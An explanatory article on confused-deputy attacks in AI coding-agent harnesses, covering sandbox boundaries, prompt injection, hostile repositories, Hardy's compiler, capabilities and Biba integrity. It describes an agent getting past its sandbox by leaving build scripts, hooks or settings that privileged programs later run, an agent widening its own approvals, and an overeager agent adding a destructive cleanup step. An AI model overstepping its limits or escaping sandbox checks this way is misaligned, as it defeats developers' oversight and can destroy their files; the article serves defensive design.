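# Confused-deputy attacks through the privileged components of AI agent harnesses

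## The parts of an agent harness and the privileges each holds

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. Agents that write software often work on a developer's own computer, where they may change only certain files and run only certain programs. The software around them (the code editor, the version-control system Git, the build pipeline) usually runs with more authority. That difference can produce a *confused deputy*, a program misled into using its authority for someone who lacks it. With agents, the deputy is often a program that runs or trusts a file the agent wrote earlier.

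An agent's *harness* is the software that turns a model into an agent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding harnesses, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. It divides the harness into seven subsystems: the loop that alternates between model and tools, the connection to the model, the tools themselves, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and extension points. The smallest of the eleven, a research tool, omits sub-agents and implements the other subsystems in about 100 lines of Python.

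That division groups parts by function, but security depends on their authority, which can differ among parts with the same function. For example, the tools of one harness may include a tightly restricted command line and a helper program that can do whatever the developer's account can do.

### One task, from request to saved state

Alder is an invented harness that runs inside a code editor on a developer's laptop. The developer opens a project folder and asks the agent to find out why a test of the date-parsing function fails and fix the problem. The project folder is the *workspace*, the folder the agent may normally write to.

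Alder first builds the *context*, the text it sends to the model with each call. The context contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, an instruction file from the project, notes from earlier sessions and the developer's request. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) divides the cycle common to mainstream harnesses into six phases: initializing, building the context, calling the model, deciding between a final answer and a tool, collecting the tool's result, and checking whether the context has grown too long. The model retains nothing between calls, so in the design that *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) describes, the harness must resend anything meant to shape the next response. The developer's request, a comment in a source file and the output of a test therefore all reach the model as text in the same context.

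The model's reply is text too. It names a tool and supplies the arguments, such as the test command to run. *From Prompt to Harness* explains that a proposed file change remains part of the reply until the harness accepts and dispatches it. The model on its own therefore has no power over the laptop. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the Alder task. The agent runs the failing test, reads the relevant files, applies an edit and continues until the tests pass. The harness appends each result to the conversation and sends the whole history with the next call.

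Before running a tool call, Alder does a permission check. It compares the call with its rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the developer. An *approval* is a person's permission for an action, given once or as a standing rule. In some products, a second model now does part of this work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier model reviews actions. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. An action may therefore pass a permission check without any person looking at it.

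If the call is a shell command, Alder runs it in a *sandbox*, a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what the agent's processes can read, write or reach. According to Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, approval determines whether an action can run without confirmation, while sandboxing determines which resources a process can use once it runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* makes the same distinction for Codex. The difference matters when a command does more than its name suggests. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, Claude Code decides whether to allow a command based on its text, before it runs, whereas the operating system applies the sandbox limits to the running process whatever the command does.

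Many agents have no sandbox. Five of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined offer no operating-system isolation by default, and a sixth isolates commands only when the user chooses to run them in a container or on a remote machine. Claude Code includes a sandbox, but the user has to turn it on.

When the test passes, the session leaves behind the corrected source file, as intended. Alder also keeps a transcript, any approval that the developer saved as a standing rule, and a short memory file of facts about the project for next time. Products differ in who writes and checks such memory. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex has a background sub-agent consolidate memories without human review, while Gemini CLI, Google's agent, puts what it extracts from past sessions in an inbox for the user to inspect. Either way, what one session saves can become part of another session's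 context.

### The programs around the agent

The date-parsing task involved software besides the model and its tools. Some of it belongs to Alder, and some was already on the laptop. A *privileged component* is any part of the harness or its surroundings that can do things the agent is not allowed to do.

*Hooks* are commands that a tool runs automatically when a specified event occurs. Anthropic's *Hooks guide* gives the harmless example of a desktop notification that appears whenever the agent needs input. Git also has hooks, which run on events such as a commit.

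Editor extensions add support for a programming language or tool by finding the project's interpreter, analyzing its code in the background and running its tasks. A member of the Visual Studio Code team, quoted in Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo based attacks* (2026), said that the editor and its extensions "can execute code based on files within the folder", and presented this as the source of features such as autocompletion and test running.

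A *tool server* is a separate program that offers the agent extra tools, such as access to a database or an issue tracker. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that eight of the eleven harnesses support. A *daemon* is a background service that carries out requests with its own authority. A common example on developers' machines is the service that builds and starts software containers. A *continuous-integration runner* is a machine, usually remote, that builds and tests the project each time someone pushes a change. It often holds the credentials for publishing the result.

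The sandbox covers few of these parts. In Claude Code, it applies to shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and Anthropic lists hooks, local tool servers, language-analysis servers and several helper commands as running with the user's full access. Users can configure Visual Studio Code to extend its sandbox to tool servers and language servers. Even running the agent in a virtual machine may not isolate its helpers. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives the agent its own virtual machine but runs local tool servers registered through Docker's gateway on the host, which is the developer's computer.

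### Who can do what in the example harness

Alder follows the common pattern but simplifies it by letting the agent write anywhere in the workspace. That includes the project's build files, editor settings, Alder's project settings and hook definitions, the instruction file and the memory file. Transcripts and standing approvals are stored in the developer's home folder, which the agent cannot reach. The sandbox blocks access to the network and the container daemon unless the developer allows it.

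| Part | Authority it runs with | Can read | Can write | Can execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None on the laptop | The context Alder sends | Nothing directly | Nothing; it proposes tool calls |
| Agent's file tools | Developer's account, within Alder's permission rules | Workspace | Workspace | Nothing |
| Agent's shell commands | Developer's account, within the sandbox | Workspace and system files, no credentials | Workspace and a temporary folder | Any program, under the same sandbox limits |
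| Alder's main process | Developer's account | All the developer's files | All the developer's files, including transcripts and standing approvals | Tool calls, hooks and tool servers |
| Hooks (Alder's and Git's) | Developer's account | All the developer's files | All the developer's files | The command in the hook, when its event occurs |
| Editor and extensions | Developer's account | All the developer's files | All the developer's files | Project tasks, interpreters and code-analysis programs |
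| Local tool server | Developer's account, plus credentials for the outside service | The developer's files and the service's data | The developer's files and the service's data | Its own tools, at the agent's request |
| Container daemon | Administrator | Whole machine | Whole machine | Containers, for any program that can reach it |
| Continuous-integration runner | The project's automation account | The pushed project and its build secrets | Build results, packages, deployments | Build scripts and pipeline settings from the project |

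The agent has few privileges, but it can write to the workspace, and most of the more privileged parts take some of their instructions from files there. According to Docker, build files typically run when someone builds or installs the software, pipeline settings take effect on a push, and editor settings can start tasks when the developer opens the folder. Docker advises treating files an agent has changed like contributions from an untrusted stranger, and checking Git hooks separately because Git's ordinary list of changes omits them.

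Real products are stricter than Alder on this point. Codex keeps Git's metadata and the agent's own settings folders read-only inside the otherwise writable workspace. Claude Code's sandbox protects a longer list of files because, according to Anthropic, a sandboxed command that could write to them might widen its own permissions or set up a hook that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, lists blocking writes to configuration files, wherever they are located, as a mandatory control.

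Such a table for a real product needs to state the product's version, because harnesses are updated often. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and their worked example includes an update that installed without any action by the user.

### The three layers of a sandbox boundary

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) argue in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that a sandbox's boundary has at least three layers, which they call direct execution, workspace writes and host trust.

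Direct execution covers what the agent's own processes can run. In Alder, this includes the test command, which the operating system confines. Workspace writes cover the files the agent can create or change. Alder has to permit these because the agent must edit the project to repair the date parser. Host trust covers what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files.

The sandbox does not restrict that last layer because its limits apply to processes. The limits end when the agent's command ends, and the file it leaves behind is an ordinary file in the developer's folder. If the editor reads the file an hour later and starts a program because of its contents, the operating system has no rule to apply, since one of the developer's own programs is reading the developer's own file. NVIDIA similarly notes that someone who can write certain settings files can get code to run once a different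 process executes them, even where the agent has no command line. Cohen and colleagues report that nearly every boundary failure they reproduced in four products took this form, though they work for a company that sells monitoring of these handoffs, which is a reason for some caution about their emphasis.

Watching the agent's tool calls does not close the gap either. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGATE* that a check at the moment of the call can expose the proposed action, but not the effects that later processes and remote services produce. Alder's transcript would record that the agent edited a file, but not what the editor did with the file afterwards.

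The layers can also vary independently. A virtual machine gives strong control over direct execution, but if it shares the workspace with the host, the agent's changes appear on the host immediately. Docker offers an alternative in which the agent works on a private copy of the repository, so its writes don't reach the host's programs until the developer fetches them. The agent can still read the original folder, including any passwords someone left in it.

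### How trouble starts

An agent may write a harmful file because of *prompt injection*, which is text in the material it reads that it follows as if it were an instruction. For example, the Alder agent might consult a web page about date formats that contains a sentence addressed to AI agents. The page and the developer's request both arrive as text in the context, so the model has to infer which carries authority, and it can get this wrong. A standing instruction to ignore such sentences helps only up to a point. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* notes that instructions guide the model but do not enforce anything.

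A hostile repository is a project in which someone has planted harmful settings, tasks or hooks before the developer downloads it. These can take effect without misleading the model, because the editor or the harness loads them directly. The usual defense is a *workspace-trust prompt*, a question, shown when the developer opens a folder, about whether they trust its authors. If the developer answers no, the editor enters what Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* calls Restricted Mode, which disables or limits agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, workspace settings and extensions. If the developer answers yes, those features are enabled for the whole folder, and tool servers that the project defines can start without a further question. Because the prompt concerns trust in the people who wrote the project, it is poorly suited to files that an agent adds later.

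Trouble can also start without an attacker. Anthropic lists honest mistakes and "overeager behavior" among the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. Suppose the Alder agent decides that stale files are causing the test failure and adds a cleanup step to the build script, but names the wrong folder. The step fails harmlessly in the sandbox because the folder is outside the workspace. The developer then runs the same build from an ordinary terminal and it deletes the files, which a filter for malicious text would not have prevented.

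## Hardy's compiler and the definition of a confused deputy

The term *confused deputy* comes from an accident with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described the accident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier, with inessential details changed.

### The overwritten billing file

Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and colleagues had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write files in its own directory.

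The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were also in SYSX. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the license. The debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the user meant harm, but the result would have been the same either way.

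The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the license. The user could write a set of files U, and the license covered a set of files L. The system allowed the compiler to write any file in either set, U ∪ L.

| File | User may write it (U) | License covers it (L) | System's decision (U ∪ L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of the user's own | Yes | No | Allow |
| (SYSX)STAT | No | Yes | Allow |
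| (SYSX)BILL | No | Yes | Allow |

The correct decision depends on what the compiler is writing. The user chooses where debugging output goes, so the system should have checked U alone and refused BILL. The compiler writes statistics for its own purposes, so the system should have checked L alone for those. But the request contained only a file name, and the compiler had no way to indicate which authority it was relying on. Requiring both authorities would have stopped the compiler from writing to any file in the table, since none is in both sets. STAT and BILL have identical rows, so a user could have destroyed the statistics in the same way. Hardy reminds anyone attempting a different solution that STAT needs protection too.

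### The repairs Hardy considered

Hardy first considers checks inside the compiler. It could refuse to send debugging output to another directory, but users had good reasons to want that. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

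The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it but, according to Hardy, became wrong when the compiler received the license. To find the error, someone would have had to check every case in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change was not obvious. An agent can create a similar problem without any change in a program's authority, by writing settings that only the developer used to write.

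Changing the operating system's rules was no easier. Each new clause allowing programs to open files in some situation created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", meaning choose one of its two authorities before making a request. The compiler could now ask to open the debugging file under the user's authority alone, so a request for BILL would fail. This solved the immediate problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of authority besides file access. There was no obvious way to generalize the call, and supporting it meant changes in many parts of the system.

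### Naming a file and being allowed to use it

The system used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write and another to authorize it to write there, which Hardy saw as a sign of poor design. A *capability* is a single unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it.

In the capability version, the compiler already holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for the debugging file with the compile request. The compiler writes statistics with its own capability and debugging output with the user's. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for it to pass to the compiler. Knowing the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler no longer opens files by name, so neither STAT nor BILL needs a special rule.

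*The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, shows how to do this in Unix. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, which is a number that refers to the open file. A process cannot reach a new file by guessing a descriptor; it has to inherit one or receive it from another process.

Hardy's company, Key Logic, built the KeyKOS operating system entirely on capabilities. Its developers had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage. Hardy, describing his own company's product, reports that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He also warns that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the advantages.

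### Why access lists and capabilities are not equivalent

Hardy left it as an exercise to show that *access control lists* do not solve the compiler's problem. An access control list is attached to a resource and specifies who may use it. Many computer scientists regarded these lists as equivalent to capabilities because both can represent the same *access matrix*, a table of permissions with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each resource. An access control list stores one column and a list of capabilities stores one row, so the two appear to differ only in how they organize the same permissions.

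*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this the Equivalence Myth. The paper points out that the matrix is a snapshot and doesn't specify how permissions may change, although the rules for changing them affect how secure a system is. The matrix also doesn't show how subjects refer to resources. An access list points from the resource to the subject, so the subject needs some other way to refer to the resource, such as a file name. Anyone can say or copy a file name, even without permission to use the file. A capability points from the subject to the resource, so it can both designate the resource and authorize its use. The paper calls this property "no designation without authority" and argues that no access-list system can have it.

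"Capability Myths Demolished" defines *ambient authority* as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone judged worthy. Unix file permissions are ambient because a program that opens a file presents no particular credential, and the request simply succeeds or fails. With ambient authority, the compiler cannot use one permission to write statistics and another to write debugging output.

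Removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable but does not guarantee that a program will avoid it. A program with a separate capability for each purpose can still go wrong if it tries them all until one works. Combining designation with authority gives stronger protection because each request then includes the only capability the program should use for it.

Access lists are also coarse in practice. They usually identify user accounts, so all the programs a person runs count as one subject, while capability systems distinguish individual running programs. In the table for Alder, six of the nine parts run under the developer's account, so the system's ordinary file permissions cannot distinguish the editor from a hook, or either from an agent with no sandbox.

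Tyler Close reaches a similar conclusion about access lists by a different argument. In *ACLs don't*, Close argues that they cannot produce correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two parties, because the information needed is lost as messages pass between the parties. Close attributes to this error cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, and that site accepts the request as the visitor's own.

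Critics have objected that capabilities spread uncontrollably and that no one can revoke them. Miller and colleagues reply that in the capability systems people have built, a program can give a capability only to programs it already has a capability to contact. An owner can make access revocable by handing out a capability for an intermediary that forwards requests, and can later turn off the forwarding.

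File names cause problems even without ambient authority. In *String processing errors*, part of a 2026 mailing-list discussion, Shapiro wrote that changing what a name refers to can cause almost any problem that exploiting ambient authority can. A program may check a path correctly and still be wrong about which file it refers to.

### What capabilities cannot prevent

Rajani, Garg and Rezk tested these claims mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They designed a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and every piece of code has a maximum authority. Code may write to a location only if the code's authority is at least as high as the owner's. The access-control version enforces this rule at each write. The capability version checks every value that code computes, so that code never obtains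 a write capability it is not entitled to use.

To represent an attack, they leave a gap in a program where an adversary can insert any commands, which run with the adversary's authority. They also choose a set of locations that the adversary would like to change. Let *final(c, r)* be the value in location *r* after the whole program has run with commands *c* in the gap, and *alone(c, r)* the value after *c* has run by itself. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every *c* and every *r* in the set, at least one of these conditions holds:

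- **No adversary control:** *final(c, r) = final(c′, r)* for every other choice of commands *c′*. Nothing the adversary does makes a difference to the location.
- **Direct adversary write:** *final(c, r) = alone(c″, r)* for some commands *c″*. The adversary could have put the same value there without a deputy.

Hardy's compiler fails both conditions for BILL. Different source programs would leave different contents in BILL, and the user could not have written any of those contents there directly. The capability version of the language stops this attack because the user's code can never obtain the capability for BILL.

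However, Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities do not stop every confused-deputy attack. In one counterexample, the deputy copies a value from a location the adversary can write to into a location the adversary cannot write to. The deputy is already entitled to write to the destination, and no one gives it a misleading reference. Rajani and colleagues compare this to a database injection attack, where hostile input reaches protected records through a web server. In a second counterexample, the deputy writes one of two fixed values depending on a flag that the adversary controls. In a third, the deputy uses a write capability that was in memory before the program started, and the adversary supplies only the value.

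They do prove that capabilities suffice under certain restrictions. Code with more authority than the adversary must not start with a capability for any protected location the adversary wants to change, unless the programmer has specifically exempted that code. No such capability may be in memory at the start, either. By their own assessment, these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. A deputy usually needs access to something protected to do its job.

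The proof is compatible with most of what Miller and colleagues claimed. They said that combining designation with authority rules out the common case in which a malicious party names a resource it is not allowed to access, and the compiler example confirms this. Rajani and colleagues object to the broader suggestion, which they find in a diagram in the earlier paper, that this combination rules out all confused-deputy attacks.

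Coding agents often resemble the counterexamples more than the compiler. The editor that reads an agent's settings file already has its own authority, and nobody gives it the name of a forbidden file. Replacing file names with capabilities would therefore not be enough, although an editor with fewer capabilities could do less damage.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, identifies a further limit of capabilities. A capability ties a name to an authority for a single call, so the protection fails if a program keeps the capability and later uses it while handling an unrelated request.

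Rajani and colleagues also examined *provenance tracking*, a defense that labels each value according to whose data has influenced it. If the labels account for influence through branches in the program, the system can block low-authority data from affecting a protected location. They prove that this stops every attack in their language without the restrictions that capabilities required. However, it also halts some harmless programs, including one that chooses between two values based on less trusted data when no adversary is present.

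Their definition needed an exception to be usable. In their version, the compiler charges for each use, so a user who submits a longer program legitimately changes the bill. They let the programmer mark such code as *endorsed*, meaning that the deputy is intended to act on someone else's input, and the definition ignores endorsed code. A program that tests an agent's code would need the same exemption, since its purpose is to run that code. The mathematics does not determine which code should be exempt. The definition also covers only changes to data, so it does not apply to a deputy tricked into revealing a secret.

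Rajani and colleagues believed they had given the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks. Miller had cited a formalization of the problem in Fred Spiessens's thesis during a web-standards discussion, so they may have been first only for programming languages.

### A definition for language-model agents

In March 2026, a framework for agent security gave a much shorter formal definition. It treats users, agents, documents and databases all as *sources*. A set of pairs, R, records which sources may access or send data to which others. The symbol ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in", so (user, database) ∈ R means that the user may access the database. When an agent's action accesses some target, the agent is a confused deputy if

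(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. For example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has administrative access to the database and answers.

The definition distinguishes a confused deputy from two other failures. In the framework's account of prompt injection, the command comes from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. In "capability misuse", the agent uses a permission it has for something the task does not call for. A perfect filter for injected instructions would not flag the request in the salary example, because the employee typed it. The agent should have applied the employee's permissions instead of its own.

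If the compiler is treated as the agent, the formula correctly identifies the overwriting of BILL. But it also flags every ordinary write to STAT, because the compiler has permission to write to that file and the user doesn't. The framework's explanation describes the agent as an intermediary for the user, but the formula has no condition about what caused the action.

In Gallo's definition, U is any user, D is any deputy, and a privilege is an operation on a resource. A confused deputy occurs when U lacks the privilege, D has it, U sends D a request, and D exercises the privilege as a consequence. Even this may be too broad, because it could cover the compiler writing its statistics to STAT when someone runs it. Gallo therefore adds a refinement based on what the requester was entitled to *cause*, rather than do directly. Writing STAT is the compiler's own housekeeping. A payment service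 that moves a customer's money is legitimate delegation, because the customer may cause the payment without having any access to the bank's systems. Overwriting BILL is confusion, because the request designated the file and the user had no right to cause the change.

### When the agent is the weaker party

Much writing on AI security treats the agent as the deputy. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, suggests viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, the language model holds the authority that the attacker wants to misuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways the agent's case differs from Hardy's. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority comes through a chain of people, programs and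 services. The hostile request arrives inside a document, email or tool result instead of as an explicit call.

In a restricted coding agent, the positions can be reversed, with the agent as the party that lacks authority and the harness or a program around it as the deputy. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, draws the boundary this way for agents that handle payments and similar tasks. The model is untrusted, and the software that runs its tool calls becomes a confused deputy if it checks only that the tool exists and the arguments have the right format. A correctly formatted refund may still go to the wrong account. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that none of them checked by default whether the particular values in a call were authorized. (The "capability gates" of the title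 control which tools a model can see. They are not capabilities in Hardy's sense.)

*Approval Laundering* (2026) likewise identifies the coding harness as the deputy. It attributes the confusion to the harness's failure to recheck a permission before acting on it, which can happen without malice.

The March definition does not fit this arrangement. When the developer's terminal deleted files by running the Alder agent's faulty cleanup step, the permissions were:

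- (developer, files) ∈ R
- (agent, files) ∉ R
- (terminal, files) ∈ R

Under the formula, a case involves a confused deputy only if the user lacks access. The developer has access, so this case doesn't qualify. The formula also doesn't cover the deletion, because it applies only to actions the agent takes. The agent's only relevant action was to edit a build script in the workspace, which it was allowed to do.

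Changing the roles gives a more suitable condition: (agent, target) ∉ R and (privileged component, target) ∈ R. This covers the deletion, but it also covers every time the developer's editor saves a file that the agent is not allowed to write, so it still needs Gallo's condition about cause. With the agent as U and the terminal as D, Gallo's definition comes close to the Alder case. However, the agent never sent the terminal a request. It only left a file, so the definition applies only if that file counts as a request that another program receives later.

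Other parts of the March framework partly address this. It has a separate category for *memory poisoning*, in which malicious information saved earlier leads to a wrong permission decision later. It also lists as an open problem that its checks miss sequences of actions that are harmless individually but create a vulnerability together.

Gallo's approach has a related gap, since it limits what a request can cause but not when a program may start a new action on its own authority. A program under an attacker's influence could treat an action caused by someone else's request as its own housekeeping, and Gallo leaves the problem of telling the two apart to future work. The same problem arises in an editor that runs a task when the developer opens a folder, because the developer's click and the agent's earlier edit both helped cause the task to run.

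## When the misleading request is a file read later

The Alder agent misled the developer's terminal through a stored build script, without sending it a request. A *delayed confused deputy* is a confused deputy misled by a file or record that another party left for it to read. This term is not established, and both it and the test below are provisional. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the closest published idea, "delayed elevation", in which someone with few privileges prepares a resource that a more privileged program will act on later.

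### Four conditions

A delayed confused deputy is possible when all of these conditions hold:

1. A weaker party can write an object, such as a file, a setting or a saved record.
2. A stronger component later reads that object.
3. Reading it causes the component to execute something or to change its policy, meaning the rules it applies to later actions.
4. The component does not take account of who wrote the object.

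"Weaker" and "stronger" compare what the two parties can do to a particular target. For example, the Alder agent cannot delete files outside the workspace, but the terminal can. Two parties can differ in this way even without separate user accounts. Kaplan notes that one agent may work under a strict approval policy while another has broader tools or runs in a continuous-integration system. "Later" means any time after the write has finished, when any permission check on it is over.

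These conditions make an attack possible, but they can hold for months in a project where the agent never writes anything harmful. They are common with coding agents because, as Kaplan points out, writing arbitrary files is part of the agent's job. In a traditional service, an attacker would usually have to find a flaw to write arbitrary files.

All four conditions hold for Alder's build script. The agent can write to it, and the terminal reads it with the full authority of the developer's account, runs its steps, and treats every line alike, whoever wrote it. If any one of these conditions were false, the faulty cleanup step could not mislead the terminal.

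| Condition removed | Change to the example | What happens to the cleanup step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can write the object | Alder makes the build script read-only for the agent | The agent can only suggest the step, and the developer decides whether to add it |
| A stronger component reads it | The terminal runs builds inside the agent's sandbox | The step fails, as it did for the agent |
| Reading it has an effect | The developer opens the script in a viewer that only displays text | The step appears on the screen and nothing runs |
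| The component ignores who wrote it | The terminal detects the agent's edit and shows it to the developer before running it | The developer can see the wrong folder name and refuse |

The change in the last row gives the weakest protection, since the developer may overlook the mistake and run the step anyway. The files would then be gone, but only after someone with authority over them had made a decision about the agent's edit. A stricter terminal could use only the agent's authority to run any script the agent has changed, much as Hardy's compiler eventually opened the debugging file under the user's authority.

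A policy change can do harm even if loading it runs no new program. Suppose the agent edits Alder's project settings so that more commands run without asking for approval. When Alder's main process loads those settings at the next start, the agent's new session has fewer limits than the developer chose.

### The same test as an integrity rule

Kenneth Biba analyzed a similar problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), part of a US Air Force project to design a secure shared computer. Military rules already controlled who could read classified information. Biba studied who could change information, which may require quite different rules. For instance, anyone may need to read a database of interstate roads, but emergency planners depend on nobody corrupting it.

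Biba divides outside threats to a program into direct ones, which he compares to a knife attack, and indirect ones, which he compares to poison in someone's food. In a direct threat, the attacker writes into protected data, while in an indirect threat, the program uses data or procedures that a malicious program wrote or modified. Stopping an indirect threat requires knowing, at each access, where the information originally came from and what path it took. A terminal can't do this if it runs a build script without regard to who wrote it.

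Access control lists do not stop a user's data from indirectly influencing a file that the user may not access. In one of Biba's examples, user A may write a file that user B's program may read, and B's program may write a second file that A may not access. The lists permit each of the program's accesses, so A's data can influence the second file through B's program.

Biba's model gives an integrity level, written *il*, to every *subject* (an active program) and every *object* (a store of information). An object's level depends on how much damage its sabotage could cause. A subject's level depends on how far its user is trustworthy and on the least that its task requires, so an agent can have a lower level than the developer it works for. The *strict integrity policy*, which is what people usually mean by "the Biba model", has two rules about access to objects:

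- If subject *s* reads object *o*, then *il(s) ≤ il(o)*.
- If subject *s* writes object *o*, then *il(o) ≤ il(s)*.

A program may read only what is at least as trustworthy as itself, and write only to what is no more trustworthy than itself. Executing a file counts as reading it, because the program gets its instructions from the file.

Suppose the Alder agent has a low level and the terminal a high one. If the agent can write the build script, the rule on writing puts the script no higher than the agent. If the terminal can run the script, the rule on reading puts the terminal no higher than the script. Together they give:

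*il(terminal) ≤ il(script) ≤ il(agent)*

This contradicts the assumption that the terminal has the higher level, so the policy must block either the write or the read. Biba proves a similar result for chains of any length. If one program reads one file and writes a second, another program reads the second and writes a third, and so on, no file has a higher level than the one before it. Low-integrity data therefore cannot reach a high-integrity file through a series of programs. The proof assumes that someone has assigned the levels correctly.

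This guarantee would make Alder almost useless. The developer's editor could not open the repaired date parser, because a low-integrity agent wrote it. Biba acknowledges that the strict policy makes many objects inaccessible to a program and describes two alternatives.

Under the *low-water mark policy*, a program may read a low-integrity file, but its own integrity level then drops to match the file's. The terminal could run the agent's script but could no longer change the developer's protected files. It would need a restart to regain its old level. Biba concedes that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice.

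The *ring policy* is closer to how a developer's laptop works. It lets a program read anything but forbids it to write to an object or invoke a program at a higher level. This would stop the agent from deleting the developer's files or calling the terminal directly, but not from leaving a script for the terminal to run. Biba makes the reading program responsible for validating what it reads, and a delayed confused deputy is a program that fails to do so.

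The four conditions correspond to a rule between the strict policy and the ring policy: *data from a low-integrity source must not steer a high-integrity process unchecked*. Steering a process means making it execute something or change its policy, so the editor may still display the agent's work. A check has to consider the data's source, so confirming only that a settings file has the right format is not enough.

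The rule also covers some failures that involve no delay. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in the command-line version of Codex. Up to version 0.38.0, the harness could base its sandbox boundary on a value the model had generated, so low-integrity data could steer a high-integrity process without first being stored in a file. Version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on where the user started the session.

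Windows has integrity labels of this general kind, as part of a feature called Mandatory Integrity Control. OpenAI considered using them when it designed a Windows sandbox for Codex, but ruled them out.

### Shell profiles and simple persistence

Delayed confused deputies existed long before coding agents. A *shell profile* is a file of commands that a command-line shell runs whenever it starts, usually to set up the user's preferences. Kaplan gives the example of PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line shell, which runs the same profile with administrator rights if the user starts it as an administrator. A program with only ordinary rights can therefore change the profile and wait for the user to do that. For this reason, people often start administrator sessions with an option that skips the profile.

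The same change to the same file may also give an attacker no new privileges. *Event Triggered Execution*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's catalog of attackers' techniques, distinguishes the two outcomes. A changed profile gives the attacker *persistence*, because the added commands run in each new session. It gives the attacker more privileges only if an account with higher privileges, such as a domain administrator's, loads it.

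However, even the developer's ordinary shell has more authority than a sandboxed agent. A change to the shell's profile would give ordinary malware only persistence, but it could let the agent's commands run with the developer's full authority. Alder prevents this by blocking the agent from writing to the home folder, where the developer's shell profile is stored.

### Differences from similar attacks

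Prompt injection misleads a model, while a delayed confused deputy is often an ordinary program that does not interpret language. An attack may use both. Kaplan describes injection as a way to gain influence over an agent, which is of limited use while the agent remains constrained. A stored file can carry that influence to a less constrained program. Each can also occur alone. Alder's cleanup step came from an honest mistake, and an injected agent with access to email could leak a message without storing anything. The two overlap when the later reader is also a model, such as an agent with broader permissions that loads notes from an earlier session.

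A *sandbox breakout through a kernel flaw* defeats the sandbox itself. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits on each process, so a flaw in it may let a confined process do something forbidden. In a delayed confused-deputy attack, those limits hold throughout, so a kernel patch would not stop the attack.

A delayed confused deputy is harder to distinguish from a *Trojan horse*, a program that appears useful but has a hidden harmful function. Biba uses the Trojan horse as an example of an indirect threat, and it can meet all four conditions, as when someone leaves a doctored utility in a shared folder and an administrator runs it. "Trojan horse" describes what is in the program, whereas "delayed confused deputy" describes the relation between the writer and the reader. Alder's build script was not a Trojan horse, because it had no hidden function and no malicious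 author. Conversely, a Trojan horse that runs with no more authority than its author already had does not involve a deputy.

In a *race between check and use*, someone changes a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. The usual fix is to make checking and using a single step. A delayed confused deputy may make no check at all, so an attacker doesn't need precise timing. The workspace-trust prompt is close to a race, because the developer answers once and the agent may change the files weeks later. Asking again would not help much, though, because the question is only whether the developer trusts the project's authors.

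### Hard cases

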